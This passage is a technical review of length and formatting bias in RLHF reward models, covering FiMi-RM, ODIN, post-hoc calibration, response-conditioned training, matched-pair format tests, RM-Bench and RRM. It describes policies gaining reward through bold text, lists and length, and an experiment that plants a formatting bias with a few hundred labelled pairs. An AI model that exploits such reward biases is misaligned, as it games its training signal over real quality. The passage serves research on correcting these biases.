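According to a simulated judge, the models trained only on length beat the starting model 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for PPO with the learned reward models. The judge does not seem to have simply preferred long answers. When they picked the longest of eight samples from the starting model, the win rates were only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. They suggest that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of adding words, such as repetition, and so pushes the model towards more descriptive answers.

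Their attempts to remove the length bias had mixed results. Dropping pairs until length differences were symmetric removed the correlation on WebGPT but left the reward model at 52.6% accuracy, barely above chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62. The method worked well on Stack, where reinforcement learning produced answers of 148 tokens instead of 257, and the judge preferred them to those from standard PPO 57% of the time. Adding pairs in which a response to the correct prompt is preferred to a response to a different prompt cut the WebGPT correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 without lowering accuracy.

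These were small models from 2023. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model prefers verbose answers to mathematics questions, while state-of-the-art ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

### FiMi-RM: fit the bias, then remove it

A common correction, used by Dong and colleagues, subtracts a fixed amount per character from the score. This assumes that length affects the score linearly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind SLiC-HF) introduces FiMi-RM, a three-stage method that uses a small network to learn the shape of the relationship instead.

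The first is ordinary BT training on about half of the data, which leaves the length bias in place on purpose.

In the second stage, the reward model stays fixed while the small network, with about 6,400 parameters, is trained to predict the reward model's scores. The network's only input is the number of tokens in the response, so it can only learn how scores vary with length. Training maximises the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting curve rises steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and in places dips slightly.

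In the third stage, the reward model trains again with an added penalty:

loss = BT loss + |correlation between scores and the fitted curve|

The BT loss keeps the model predicting preferences, and the penalty pushes its scores away from the curve. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small network can keep learning the reward model's bias if it changes shape.

Zhao and colleagues calculate the penalty's correlation over a batch of responses to different prompts. A reward model could therefore reduce the penalty by subtracting a constant from every score on prompts that usually get long answers. As discussed earlier, such an offset doesn't change any preferences. The drop in this correlation is therefore not enough to show that the method works, and the accuracy split is better evidence.

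Zhao and colleagues trained on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH dataset and tested on 5,000 others. The preferred response is longer in 58% of the test pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent. ODIN, a method covered below, uses a separate output for length.

| Base model | Correction | All pairs | Preferred response longer | Preferred response shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
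| Qwen2.5-7B | length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | none | 66.4 | 80.9 | 47.6 |
| Gemma2-9B | length penalty | 67.3 | 79.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8 | 76.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3 | 69.1 | 66.4 |

The uncorrected Gemma model does worse than guessing when the shorter response is the preferred one, which is hard to explain without a length bias. FiMi-RM nearly closes the gap with little change in overall accuracy. A preprint of the paper by Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) shows the same shift for a smaller Qwen model, though overall accuracy fell by more, from 70.7% to 68.0%.

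Zhao and colleagues argue that the accuracy lost on the first group came only from a shortcut, and some of it surely did. But a perfect judge of quality would also have a gap if better answers in this dataset tend to be longer, and nobody knows how large that gap should be. FiMi-RM might therefore have removed some real information about quality along with the bias. The reward model also made fewer updates than the ordinary one, about 590 out of 938 steps, because the other steps trained the small network. This makes training about a quarter faster, and the overall accuracy looks rather good for the number of pairs the model learned from.

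Trained policies give a more useful test. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers, and separately to relabel 8,000 pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives the percentage length-controlled win rate against the starting model, with the average length in characters in brackets.

| Correction | Qwen, best of 8 | Qwen, DPO | Gemma, best of 8 | Gemma, DPO |
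|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3 (638) | 58.6 (1,089) | 62.9 (756) | 57.4 (1,135) |
| Length penalty | 69.2 (620) | 57.7 (980) | 62.7 (712) | 57.8 (1,077) |
| ODIN | 71.4 (512) | 58.9 (1,044) | 63.5 (684) | 58.0 (905) |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6 (543) | 62.2 (757) | 66.7 (534) | 59.5 (773) |

FiMi-RM has the highest win rate in every column. The raw win rates, which aren't adjusted for length, also favour it, even though the judge's length bias works against shorter answers. With reinforcement learning (GRPO), the length-controlled win rate rose from 58.8% to 67.4% while answers shrank from 1,285 characters to 999. On the more varied RLHFlow data, it rose from 62.0% to 66.6%, but answers were only 2% shorter, so the change in length can't explain all of that gain.

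There is decent evidence for removing length bias during training, but little for using a non-linear curve to do it. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line and kept everything else the same, Qwen's best-of-eight win rate fell from 72.6% to 71.7%. With 805 instructions, each figure has a sampling error of around 1.6 points. A polynomial did worse than no correction, at 67.1%.

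### A separate output for length

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs on top of a shared network. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), one output captures length and the other captures quality, and developers discard the length output before training the language model. The separate length output is meant to keep length out of the quality output. ODIN measures the dependence on length with the ordinary correlation coefficient, so a curved relationship between length and the quality output can remain.

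In FiMi-RM's tests, ODIN narrowed the accuracy gap by a few points for Qwen and by more for Gemma. Policies trained with ODIN also improved, though only slightly in three of the four settings. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also re-ran ODIN in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* and found gains for five of six base models and a loss for the sixth. The two teams share members, and each was comparing ODIN with its own method, so neither is a neutral source on how well ODIN can work.

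### Calibration after training

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without changing the model. They fit a smooth curve of score against length to a large batch of scored responses, then subtract from each score the curve's value at that response's length. The fit at any length relies mostly on responses of similar length, so the curve can bend.

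In the yellow leaves example, with new invented numbers, a biased reward model gives the short correct answer 2.0 and the long one 2.6. Responses as short as the first usually score 1.2, and responses as long as the second usually score 2.2. Subtracting these usual scores leaves the short answer with 0.8 and the long one with 0.4, so the short answer now ranks higher.

The method needs no labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor. But it relies on the strong assumption, which Huang and colleagues state, that the true quality gap averages zero whatever the lengths of the two responses. This assumption is false in the 100-pair example, so the curve would treat real quality differences as length bias.

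Even so, the calibration raised average accuracy on RewardBench by 3.1 points across 33 BT reward models. The largest gain was 9.2 points and the largest loss was 1.0. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by 2.2 points on average, but score scales differ widely between reward models, so the same penalty can be too strong for one and have no effect on another. The calibration reversed more preferences in the more biased reward models, as it should.

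Choosing DPO pairs by calibrated scores raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of two language models and two reward models. For one Llama-3-8B model, the rate rose from 41.8% to 51.4%, and its answers shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. The same model reached 50.0% with the fixed penalty. DPO made the language models worse on eight standard benchmarks, but calibration reduced the decline.

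Huang and colleagues also applied this correction to a pairwise judge, GPT-4 in AlpacaEval, which compares every response with one from the same baseline. The rank correlation with an early-2024 version of Chatbot Arena rose from 0.927 to 0.974, compared with 0.975 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. A PairPM that compares two arbitrary responses has no single score to calibrate, so developers would have to model its log-odds as a function of both lengths.

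The curve also mixes prompts, and there is direct evidence that this causes trouble. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) applied the calibration to newer reward models on AlpacaEval and found that the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the correlation became negative and larger in magnitude than before for three of four strong reward models, so they now favoured shorter answers. On a set of mathematics problems, it became more positive for all four. Checking only the pooled correlation would have missed these biases.

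### Same response, different prompt

Cai and colleagues first tested ordinary BT reward models by replacing every prompt in the test set with either the words "empty prompt" or a prompt from another pair. Accuracy hardly changed. A model built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct scored 62.8% with the original prompts, 65.2% with empty ones and 60.9% with mismatched ones. Across six base models, at least 85% of preferences stayed the same, so the reward models were mostly scoring responses without regard to the prompt.

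Their method keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. Suppose the winning response in a pair has 150 words. They copy the prompt and add an instruction to use at most 100 words, which the response breaks. The reward model must then score the response higher under the original prompt than under the new one. For the losing response, they add a length instruction that it satisfies, and the model must score it higher under the new prompt. Both sides of each comparison contain the same response, so a preference for long or short responses doesn't help, and the model has to compare the response's length with what the prompt asks for. The comparisons also span different prompts, unlike those in ordinary preference data.

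Both kinds of comparison are necessary. If the model were trained only on winning responses that break their instructions, it could learn to give lower scores to any prompt with a length limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, most of the benefit disappeared.

Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response shorter and once with it longer, while keeping the content similar. On this set, ordinary BT models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN 56% to 68%, and the response-conditioned models 70% to 73%. These are large gains, although the response-conditioned models trained on about twice as many pairs and GPT-4o's rewrites may differ in more than length. When they ran PPO on a small Qwen model with their 7-billion-parameter reward model, the average answer length fell from 597 to 277, and the share of answers judged better than the starting model's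 rose from 40% to 49%. With ODIN, the average length was 336 and the share was 45%.

A BT model can use the extra data unchanged, but RLHFlow's PairPM template would need a new format with two prompts and one response, which none of these papers tries.

### When the user wants length

Some people ask for a detailed answer, and some questions need one. Zhao and colleagues concede in their limitations section that preferences may depend on length, since a thorough explanation with evidence is often better than a brief, vague one.

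In the 100-pair example, a perfect judge of quality prefers the longer response in 70 pairs. A correction that forces an even split has to reverse at least 20 of those correct judgments, which lowers agreement with the annotators from 80% to 68%.

Length-controlled evaluation doesn't determine the right length either. It estimates how a chatbot would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, and the baseline's length is arbitrary. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that for many questions the expected length is undefined. It shows that a single model's adjusted win rate can still vary between 23% and 29% depending on the length the model is told to aim for. It proposes putting the desired length in the prompt, so that the answer's length can be checked against it.

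Response-conditioned training fits that view best, because it teaches the reward model to treat length as part of the request. Cai and colleagues tested ordinary BT models on pairs of responses that both answered the question, but only one of which met a stated length limit. The models picked the right one about half the time, no better than chance. Training directly on length instructions fixed this but made the models worse at judging content. The other corrections need some adjustment to fit the view. Huang and colleagues offer a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract, and ALBM, a method Zhao and colleagues mention, varies the correction from prompt to prompt.

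*One Bias After Another* defines the target more carefully than most. A reward model may prefer longer answers on average, as long as verbosity doesn't lead it to score an incorrect answer above a correct one. Testing this requires responses of known correctness and controlled length, much as researchers use matched pairs to test for formatting bias. The correlation between reward and length is much easier to compute, but zero is the wrong target for a dataset where good answers tend to be longer.

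## Format bias in matched pairs: the lists-to-emojis study

Length is hard to vary without changing what a response contains. Bold text is easier to vary, because a developer can delete the formatting marks and leave every word in place. The two versions form a matched pair: two responses to one prompt that differ in a single feature. If a reward model consistently scores the bold version higher, the content can't be the reason.

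Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built matched pairs for six features: bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links, and affirmative openings such as "Sure, here are five countries". They tested seven judges, including the Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model and the pairwise preference model (PairPM) from RLHFlow, which Xiong had helped build.

### What people and GPT-4 chose

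The lists-to-emojis study began by counting features in existing preference data. The Arena column covers about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4 labelled the next two datasets, and the last column is RLHFlow's mixture of 700,000 pairs. Each cell gives the figure for preferred responses, then rejected ones. Every row except length gives the percentage of responses with the feature.

| Feature | Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | RLHFlow (mixed) |
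|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 | 167 / 140 |
| Bold text | 7.6 / 4.5 | 42.8 / 16.8 | 3.2 / 2.6 | 2.4 / 1.7 |
| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 61.7 / 50.0 | 34.5 / 27.9 | 15.0 / 10.8 |
| Emojis | 0.73 / 0.62 | 1.99 / 1.40 | 1.08 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.61 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 23.3 / 21.8 | 22.5 / 24.0 | 15.4 / 15.9 |
| Links | 1.20 / 1.08 | 1.58 / 1.32 | 3.17 / 2.32 | 2.15 / 1.89 |
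| Affirmative opening | 7.3 / 6.5 | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.9 / 11.7 | 5.6 / 5.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer longer responses and those with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and affirmative openings. They also conclude that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 prefers emojis and links. The counts only partly support these conclusions. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4's preferred responses are 36% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 20% for people. But in UltraFeedback the difference is only 13%, and exclamation marks and affirmative openings are more common in the rejected responses. The Arena votes also slightly favor emojis, which appear in roughly 360 winning responses and 310 losing responses, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence.

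So on length and bold text, two datasets with the same kind of judge differ more from each other than UltraFeedback differs from people's preferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback's separate ratings for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness made format less influential in GPT-4's judgments. That may be right, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the language models they compare. Counts of format features, like counts of length, also can't separate the effect of format from that of quality.

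### Removing one feature at a time

Matched pairs avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from the Arena data and generated responses with seven open language models of 6 to 9 billion parameters. For each formatting feature, they selected responses that contained it, paired each with a version that had the feature removed, and kept 200 pairs. The win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win.

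A judge that gives the feature no weight should score about 50%, perhaps by calling every pair a tie. A BT model almost never gives two different texts the same score, but if it gives the feature no weight, small accidental differences should favour each version about equally often. With 200 pairs, the standard error near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so a score from roughly 43% to 57% is compatible with no bias.

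A 50% win rate may not be the ideal, because every pair starts from a response in which a language model used the feature, and presumably the feature sometimes improved the response. For example, five countries are easier to read in a list than in a sentence. A model trained on the HelpSteer2 labels should also score above 50% on lists, since the guidelines favoured good formatting. A win rate far from 50% shows that a model responds to the feature, but people still have to judge whether it should.

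### The PairPM and the BT model

The table gives the results for the two RLHFlow models, in percent. The BT model produced no ties.

| Feature | PairPM, win rate | PairPM, ties | BT model, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 97 | 3 | 95.5 |
| Lists | 93.5 | 5 | 68.5 |
| Links | 84.75 | 8.5 | 64.5 |
| Emojis | 70.5 | 44 | 15 |
| Exclamation marks | 64.25 | 21.5 | 28.5 |
| Affirmative opening | 47.75 | 70.5 | 59.5 |

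(For lists, the paper's main results and its detailed breakdown disagree about two other judges, GPT-4 and a model called Zephyr. The figures for the PairPM and the BT model agree.)

Both models almost always prefer bold text. They differ most on emojis. The BT model's 15% for emojis is a strong bias against them, since it picked the version without emojis in 170 of 200 pairs. That 15% is further from 50% than its 68.5% for lists. Zhang and colleagues list emojis and exclamation marks as the features on which this model shows no bias, which is true only if "bias" means a preference for the feature.

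They also state that the PairPM is biased on every feature, but the 47.75% for affirmative openings, slightly below 50% rather than above it, doesn't support that. Of the 200 pairs, 141 were ties and the other 59 split 25 to 34. The ties make the standard error for this row smaller than usual, about 1.9 points, but the result is still well within the range expected from a model with no preference.

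The paper doesn't define a tie. A PairPM outputs a probability, which is rarely exactly one half, so a tie probably means the model picked a different version in each order. If so, position outweighed the affirmative opening in most of those pairs.

### Data or design

The PairPM may be more sensitive to lists because of differences in training, rather than because it reads both responses together. Dong and colleagues report using the same mixture of sources for both models, but RLHFlow released the PairPM's training pairs as a separate dataset, and Zhang and colleagues don't check whether the pairs match. The training settings also differed.

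The counts for RLHFlow's mixture predict the direction of the BT model's preference on all six features. Only emojis and exclamation marks appear more often in rejected responses, and they are the only features the BT model disfavors. The PairPM favors both. If it really was trained on the same pairs, this preference must come from elsewhere, perhaps from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, whose output layer it kept.

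The 25-point difference on lists is weak evidence about design, because two other results in the study show that data alone can change a BT model this much. OffsetBias is the same RLHFlow BT model after further training on data meant to remove several other biases. That training raised its win rate for lists from 68.5% to 84% and lowered its win rate for affirmative openings from 59.5% to 30.5%. Zhang and colleagues also trained a new BT model from the same LLaMA base on UltraFeedback pairs, and it scored 92.5% on lists, one point below the PairPM.

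Side-by-side reading could still matter. In a matched pair, the feature is the only visible difference. A PairPM can compare the two responses directly, while a BT model scores each one separately, so the PairPM might magnify a small preference. The results fit this hypothesis unevenly. The PairPM's win rates for lists and links are more extreme than the BT model's, as the hypothesis predicts. But the PairPM mostly tied on affirmative openings, and magnification can't explain the emoji result, because it would strengthen a dislike of emojis rather than reverse it.

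The other judges' results add a little support for the idea. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, which also read both responses together, preferred emojis 87% and 97% of the time. The four models that score one response at a time preferred them 15% to 55% of the time. But one of those four is a retrained version of another, and all of these judges were trained on different data. A proper test would train each design several times on the same training pairs, then test both on the matched pairs.

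### What a win rate hides

Like pairwise accuracy, a win rate doesn't measure the size of the score gap. A BT model that scored the bold version 0.02 points higher in 191 of 200 pairs would have the same 95.5% win rate as one that scored it 2 points higher in those pairs, but the second would push a language model towards bold text much more strongly.

The win rate also depends on how consistent the preference is. Suppose the score gap is a fixed bonus for lists plus normally distributed random variation. A win rate of 68.5% then means that the bonus is about 0.5 standard deviations of that variation, and 93.5% means about 1.5. The PairPM may have a larger bonus for lists, or the same bonus and less variation, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. A model with a 50% win rate may still respond to the feature, because it could strongly favor the feature in half the pairs and strongly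 disfavor it in the other half.

A PairPM's probability, averaged over both response orders to cancel position bias, measures the strength of its preference. If any average above one half counts as a win, 0.97 and 0.51 count the same. Zhang and colleagues report only wins, ties and losses. Reporting the average probability for both designs would be more informative, using the sigmoid of the score gap for the BT model to put them on the same scale.

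Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which format outweighed a difference in content, though two selected examples don't show how often this happens. In one, the prompt asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Two answers reach 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the slightly more rigorous one. After they added bold text to the other answer, GPT-4 preferred that one.

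### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested how little data it takes to create such a bias. They started from 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs with clearly different ratings and deleted every pair that contained the feature being tested. They then added a small number of matched pairs, always labelling the version with the feature as preferred, and trained BT models on the result. The table gives win rates in percent. The models in each column received matched pairs for that feature only.

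| Biased pairs added | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|
| none | 57.5 | 51.0 |
| 0.14% | 61.0 | 71.5 |
| 0.35% | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| 0.70% | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5 |

Adding list pairs equal to 0.7% of the dataset, or at most about 500 pairs, raised the win rate for lists from 51% to 77.5%. The number of pairs is smaller if the percentage refers to the dataset after the deletions. Most of the increase had already happened at 0.14%, or at most 100 pairs. The baseline's win rate for bold text was 57.5%, which Zhang and colleagues call a significant bias that survived the filtering. That rate is only about two standard errors above 50%, so the bias is less certain than the effect of the added pairs.

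The BT gradient helps explain why so few pairs are enough. The update to the last layer depends on how the two versions differ, which here is mainly the feature itself. Because the deletions removed the feature from the rest of the data, no other pair offsets this update.

The same reasoning limits what the result shows about ordinary datasets, where thousands of pairs contain lists, some in the winner and some in the loser, and 500 biased pairs would compete with them. The test pairs also came from the same procedure as the added ones, so the models may partly have learned to recognise a response from which someone had removed a list. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment only on BT models, so it can't show whether a PairPM would be easier or harder to bias.

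### From the reward model to the language model

A biased reward model matters mainly because of its effect on the language models trained with it. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model whose training data included both kinds of added pairs (0.7% bold, 1.4% lists) to train a language model that had rarely written bold text. They compared one round of direct preference optimisation (DPO), three rounds of DPO with fresh responses each round, and PPO. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show results on mathematics and programming tests.

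| Training | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| DPO, one round | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 63.4 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 64.0 |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 62.8 |

The methods that keep generating and scoring new responses increased bold text far more than one round of DPO did with the same number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the format is easier than improving the content, and that continued sampling gives the language model more chances to learn this. The programming scores barely changed, which is consistent with their explanation. AlpacaEval 2 scores rose steadily, but the benchmark's judge is a version of GPT-4, and adjusting for length doesn't remove a preference for bold text and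 lists.

The table lacks an important control, the same three rounds of DPO with a reward model trained without the added pairs. The closest comparison is the language model that Dong and colleagues trained from the same starting point with their ordinary BT model. It used bold text in 41.5% of responses and lists in 48.7%. Training with a reward model that had no added pairs can therefore lead to even more bold text, so the added pairs may account for only part of the change above.

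Best-of-N has a smaller effect because it can only choose among responses the language model already writes. With LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and the same biased reward model, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 256 raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

### Penalising a feature that is rarely there

Deleting every pair that contains bold text or a list removes almost all of the bias, but Zhang and colleagues lost 57% of their data by doing so. They therefore adapted ODIN's two outputs and correlation penalty, replacing length with the number of bold words or list items.

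Bold text is so rare in this data that many training batches contain none, and a correlation with a column of zeros is undefined. Grouping the pairs that contain the feature and skipping the penalty for the rest solved this. The table gives percentages, and its last two columns show accuracy on RewardBench, excluding pairs in which only one response has the feature.

| Correction | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
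|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| Deleting pairs with either feature | 49.0 | 52.5 | 64.4 | 81.4 |
| Penalty on both, with grouping | 50.5 | 53.0 | 72.8 | 89.7 |

The penalty brought both win rates close to 50% without reducing accuracy on these categories. Without grouping, a penalty on bold text alone reduced accuracy on Chat from 98.3% to 84.2%. To use such a penalty, developers must name the feature and count it, which is easy for bold words and much harder for an affirmative tone.

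### When the wrong answer is better formatted

Matched pairs show whether a model responds to formatting, but not whether formatting can make it choose a wrong answer. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind RRM, tested that directly in *RM-Bench*. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one response that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

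GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with headings, lists and bold text. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In three "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in three "normal" ones the styles match, and in three "hard" ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model that always scored the more elaborate response higher would get 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard pairs.

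| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow BT model | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| OffsetBias | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |

These scores (in percent) date from October 2024, and PaTaRM has since passed 70% on the hard pairs. They are useful here because they include the BT model from the matched pairs. Converting its accuracies to log-odds gives 1.86, 0.91 and −0.27. Being correct adds about 0.9 and having the more elaborate style adds about 1.1, so style counted slightly more than correctness for this model. These are rough averages over very different tasks. For instance, Skywork's accuracy on hard pairs was only 28.4% in mathematics, although its accuracy on safety prompts averaged 95.7%.

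OffsetBias scores 7 points higher than the original BT model on RM-Bench's hard pairs, even though it has a stronger preference for lists on the matched pairs. Both results can hold because RM-Bench changes length, lists and bold text together, so a model can score higher overall even if one of these biases gets worse. OffsetBias has a weaker preference for bold text than the original BT model and may have a weaker one for length.

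"Style" in RM-Bench also includes a lot of content. For chat prompts, the short correct response averages 40 tokens and the detailed one 351, so a hard pair may compare one correct sentence with several paragraphs that are mostly right. Liu and colleagues count a preference for the paragraphs as an error, which is reasonable for a factual question, but the error isn't purely one of formatting.

### Style in the labels

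A reward model may disagree with a human label because the label, rather than the model, reflects style. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *WorldPM* when they trained BT models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. With more data, the largest models got better at spotting flawed answers and at questions with a definite answer, but agreement with general human and GPT-4 preferences didn't improve.

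To see whether style was responsible, they extended the regression approach used for length. For each test pair they fitted

P(first preferred) = σ(α × score gap + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × list difference + β₃ × heading difference + β₄ × bold difference)

The β terms account for the part of the labels that style predicts, and α measures what the reward model's score adds. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed with the Arena votes better than the 7-billion-parameter model did with this control, but there was little difference without it. The control mattered much less on HelpSteer2, whose annotators worked under written guidelines. So part of the apparent stagnation came from larger models relying less on style while the voters still rewarded it. As with length alone, the regression can't show how much of that reward was really for better content.

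The training curves fit the earlier example, in which length is the better guide when the estimate of quality is weak. Very early on, the model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the preferred response was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more data, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and rose slowly on the second. Throughout, the model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' did.

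### What else a rewrite changes

All of these tests depend on each edit changing only what it is supposed to change. Deleting the marks around a bold word changes almost nothing else. But turning a list into a paragraph requires new connecting words, and removing an emoji can leave a gap in a sentence built around it. RM-Bench relies even more on rewriting, because GPT-4o summarised each response to produce the short version.

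RATE, a method that Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024, corrects for the effect of rewriting on the score by rewriting twice. Suppose a response with a list scores 2.0, and a language model's rewrite without the list scores 1.2. The same model then rewrites that version to put a list back, and the result scores 1.5. Both rewrites carry the model's habits of phrasing, so the 0.3 difference between them is a better estimate of the list's value than the 0.8 difference between the original and the first rewrite, which includes 0.5 from the rewriting.

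The method works only if rewriting has about the same side effects in both directions, which may not be true if the rewriter also tends to add points when adding a list. Zhang and colleagues compared original responses with edited ones, so any general preference for unedited text would raise all their win rates. Such a preference can't explain the BT model's bias against emojis, because it would have raised the win rate for emojis, but it could account for some of the PairPM's bias toward lists and links.

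## Training against unnamed features: RRM and Crome

RRM and Crome add training examples meant to reduce the reward model's reliance on all spurious attributes at once, including ones nobody has noticed. FiMi-RM and the penalty on bold text can't correct for unnoticed attributes.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

RRM (Liu et al.) starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which. In this graph, two quantities can affect a preference label. The contextual signal is how much better one response meets the needs of the prompt. The artifact is whatever differs between the two responses regardless of the prompt, such as length, bold text or an opening like "Sure, here is the response:". A good reward model would depend only on the contextual signal.

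Ordinary preference pairs can't always separate the contextual signal from the artifact. If the better response were always the longer one, quality and length would explain the labels equally well, however much data there was. Liu and colleagues prove this for perfect correlation. To separate the two, they keep the responses and change the prompt, which changes the contextual signal but not the artifact.

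Suppose the dataset contains the leaves question and also "How long should I boil an egg?". For the egg question, annotators preferred a long bulleted guide to a one-line answer. RRM's rules then give these labels under the leaves question:

| First response | Second response | Label |
|---|---|---|
| short leaves answer | long leaves answer | first wins (original label) |
| short leaves answer | egg guide | first wins |
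| short leaves answer | one-line egg answer | first wins |
| long leaves answer | egg guide | first wins |
| long leaves answer | one-line egg answer | first wins |
| egg guide | one-line egg answer | tie |

The long leaves answer wins twice despite its false claim about frost. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still acceptable, since a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. In the last row, the egg guide loses the advantage it had under its own prompt. A model that prefers bulleted lists regardless of the question gets this row wrong.

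For each original pair, RRM adds responses from two other prompts to create eight new examples with a preferred response and six ties. Liu and colleagues started with RLHFlow's 700,000 pairs, which would have produced about 9.8 million new examples, most of them too easy to teach the model much. They ran an ordinary reward model on a random half and kept only the examples where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. A tie has a target of 0.5, so they kept it if the model gave either response at least a 70% chance of being preferred. They kept about a third of the tested examples, which brought the training set to 2.4 million with the original pairs included.

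### Does this remove the artifact's influence?

Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that training on the extended data leaves no causal link from the artifact to the label. The added examples do balance the data. Suppose the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs. In the eight new wins, the longer response wins half the time on average, because borrowed responses are as long as the others. The six ties count as half a win for each side. Out of 15 examples, the longer response then wins

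(0.8 + 4 + 3) / 15 = 52%

and a model whose only input is length learns a bonus of 0.08 for the longer response, instead of 1.39. The filtering changes these proportions, but the lengths stayed balanced. In the original data, about 60% of preferred responses were the longer ones, while in RRM's training set the preferred responses were slightly shorter on average.

A real network can also detect whether a response is on topic, so it can fit the added examples and still favor longer on-topic responses. Suppose a Bradley-Terry (BT) reward model gives every off-topic response a score of 0, short on-topic responses 5 and long on-topic responses 6. It gives an on-topic response an over 99% chance of beating an off-topic one and predicts an exact tie between two off-topic ones, so it fits all the added examples almost perfectly. But it also gives a long on-topic response a 73% chance of beating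 a short one.

The proposition is therefore false as a general claim. According to its proof, a link from artifact to label would contradict the independence built into the new examples, but every new example contains at least one off-topic response. In best-of-N and reinforcement learning, nearly all the candidates are on topic. The method may still work in practice if networks tend to learn something simpler than the loophole, but only experiments can show whether it does.

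Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this fairly directly. They added the prefix "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data, then trained an ordinary model and an RRM on that data. They generated 8 or 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the prefix to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and had each model choose the best. The RRM chose answers with the prefix less often than the ordinary model did. Repeating the test with an emoji gave a similar result. All the candidates were on topic, so the method did more than teach the model to recognise off-topic responses. But a random prefix is an easy case because it has no connection to quality, whereas longer answers sometimes are better.

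### RRM's results in 2024

Both models in the main comparison were pairwise preference models (PairPMs) built on Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent.

| Category | Ordinary PairPM | RRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77 | 96.51 |
| Chat-Hard | 51.54 | 65.57 |
| Safety | 78.54 | 83.90 |
| Reasoning | 94.58 | 90.62 |
| Average | 80.61 | 84.15 |

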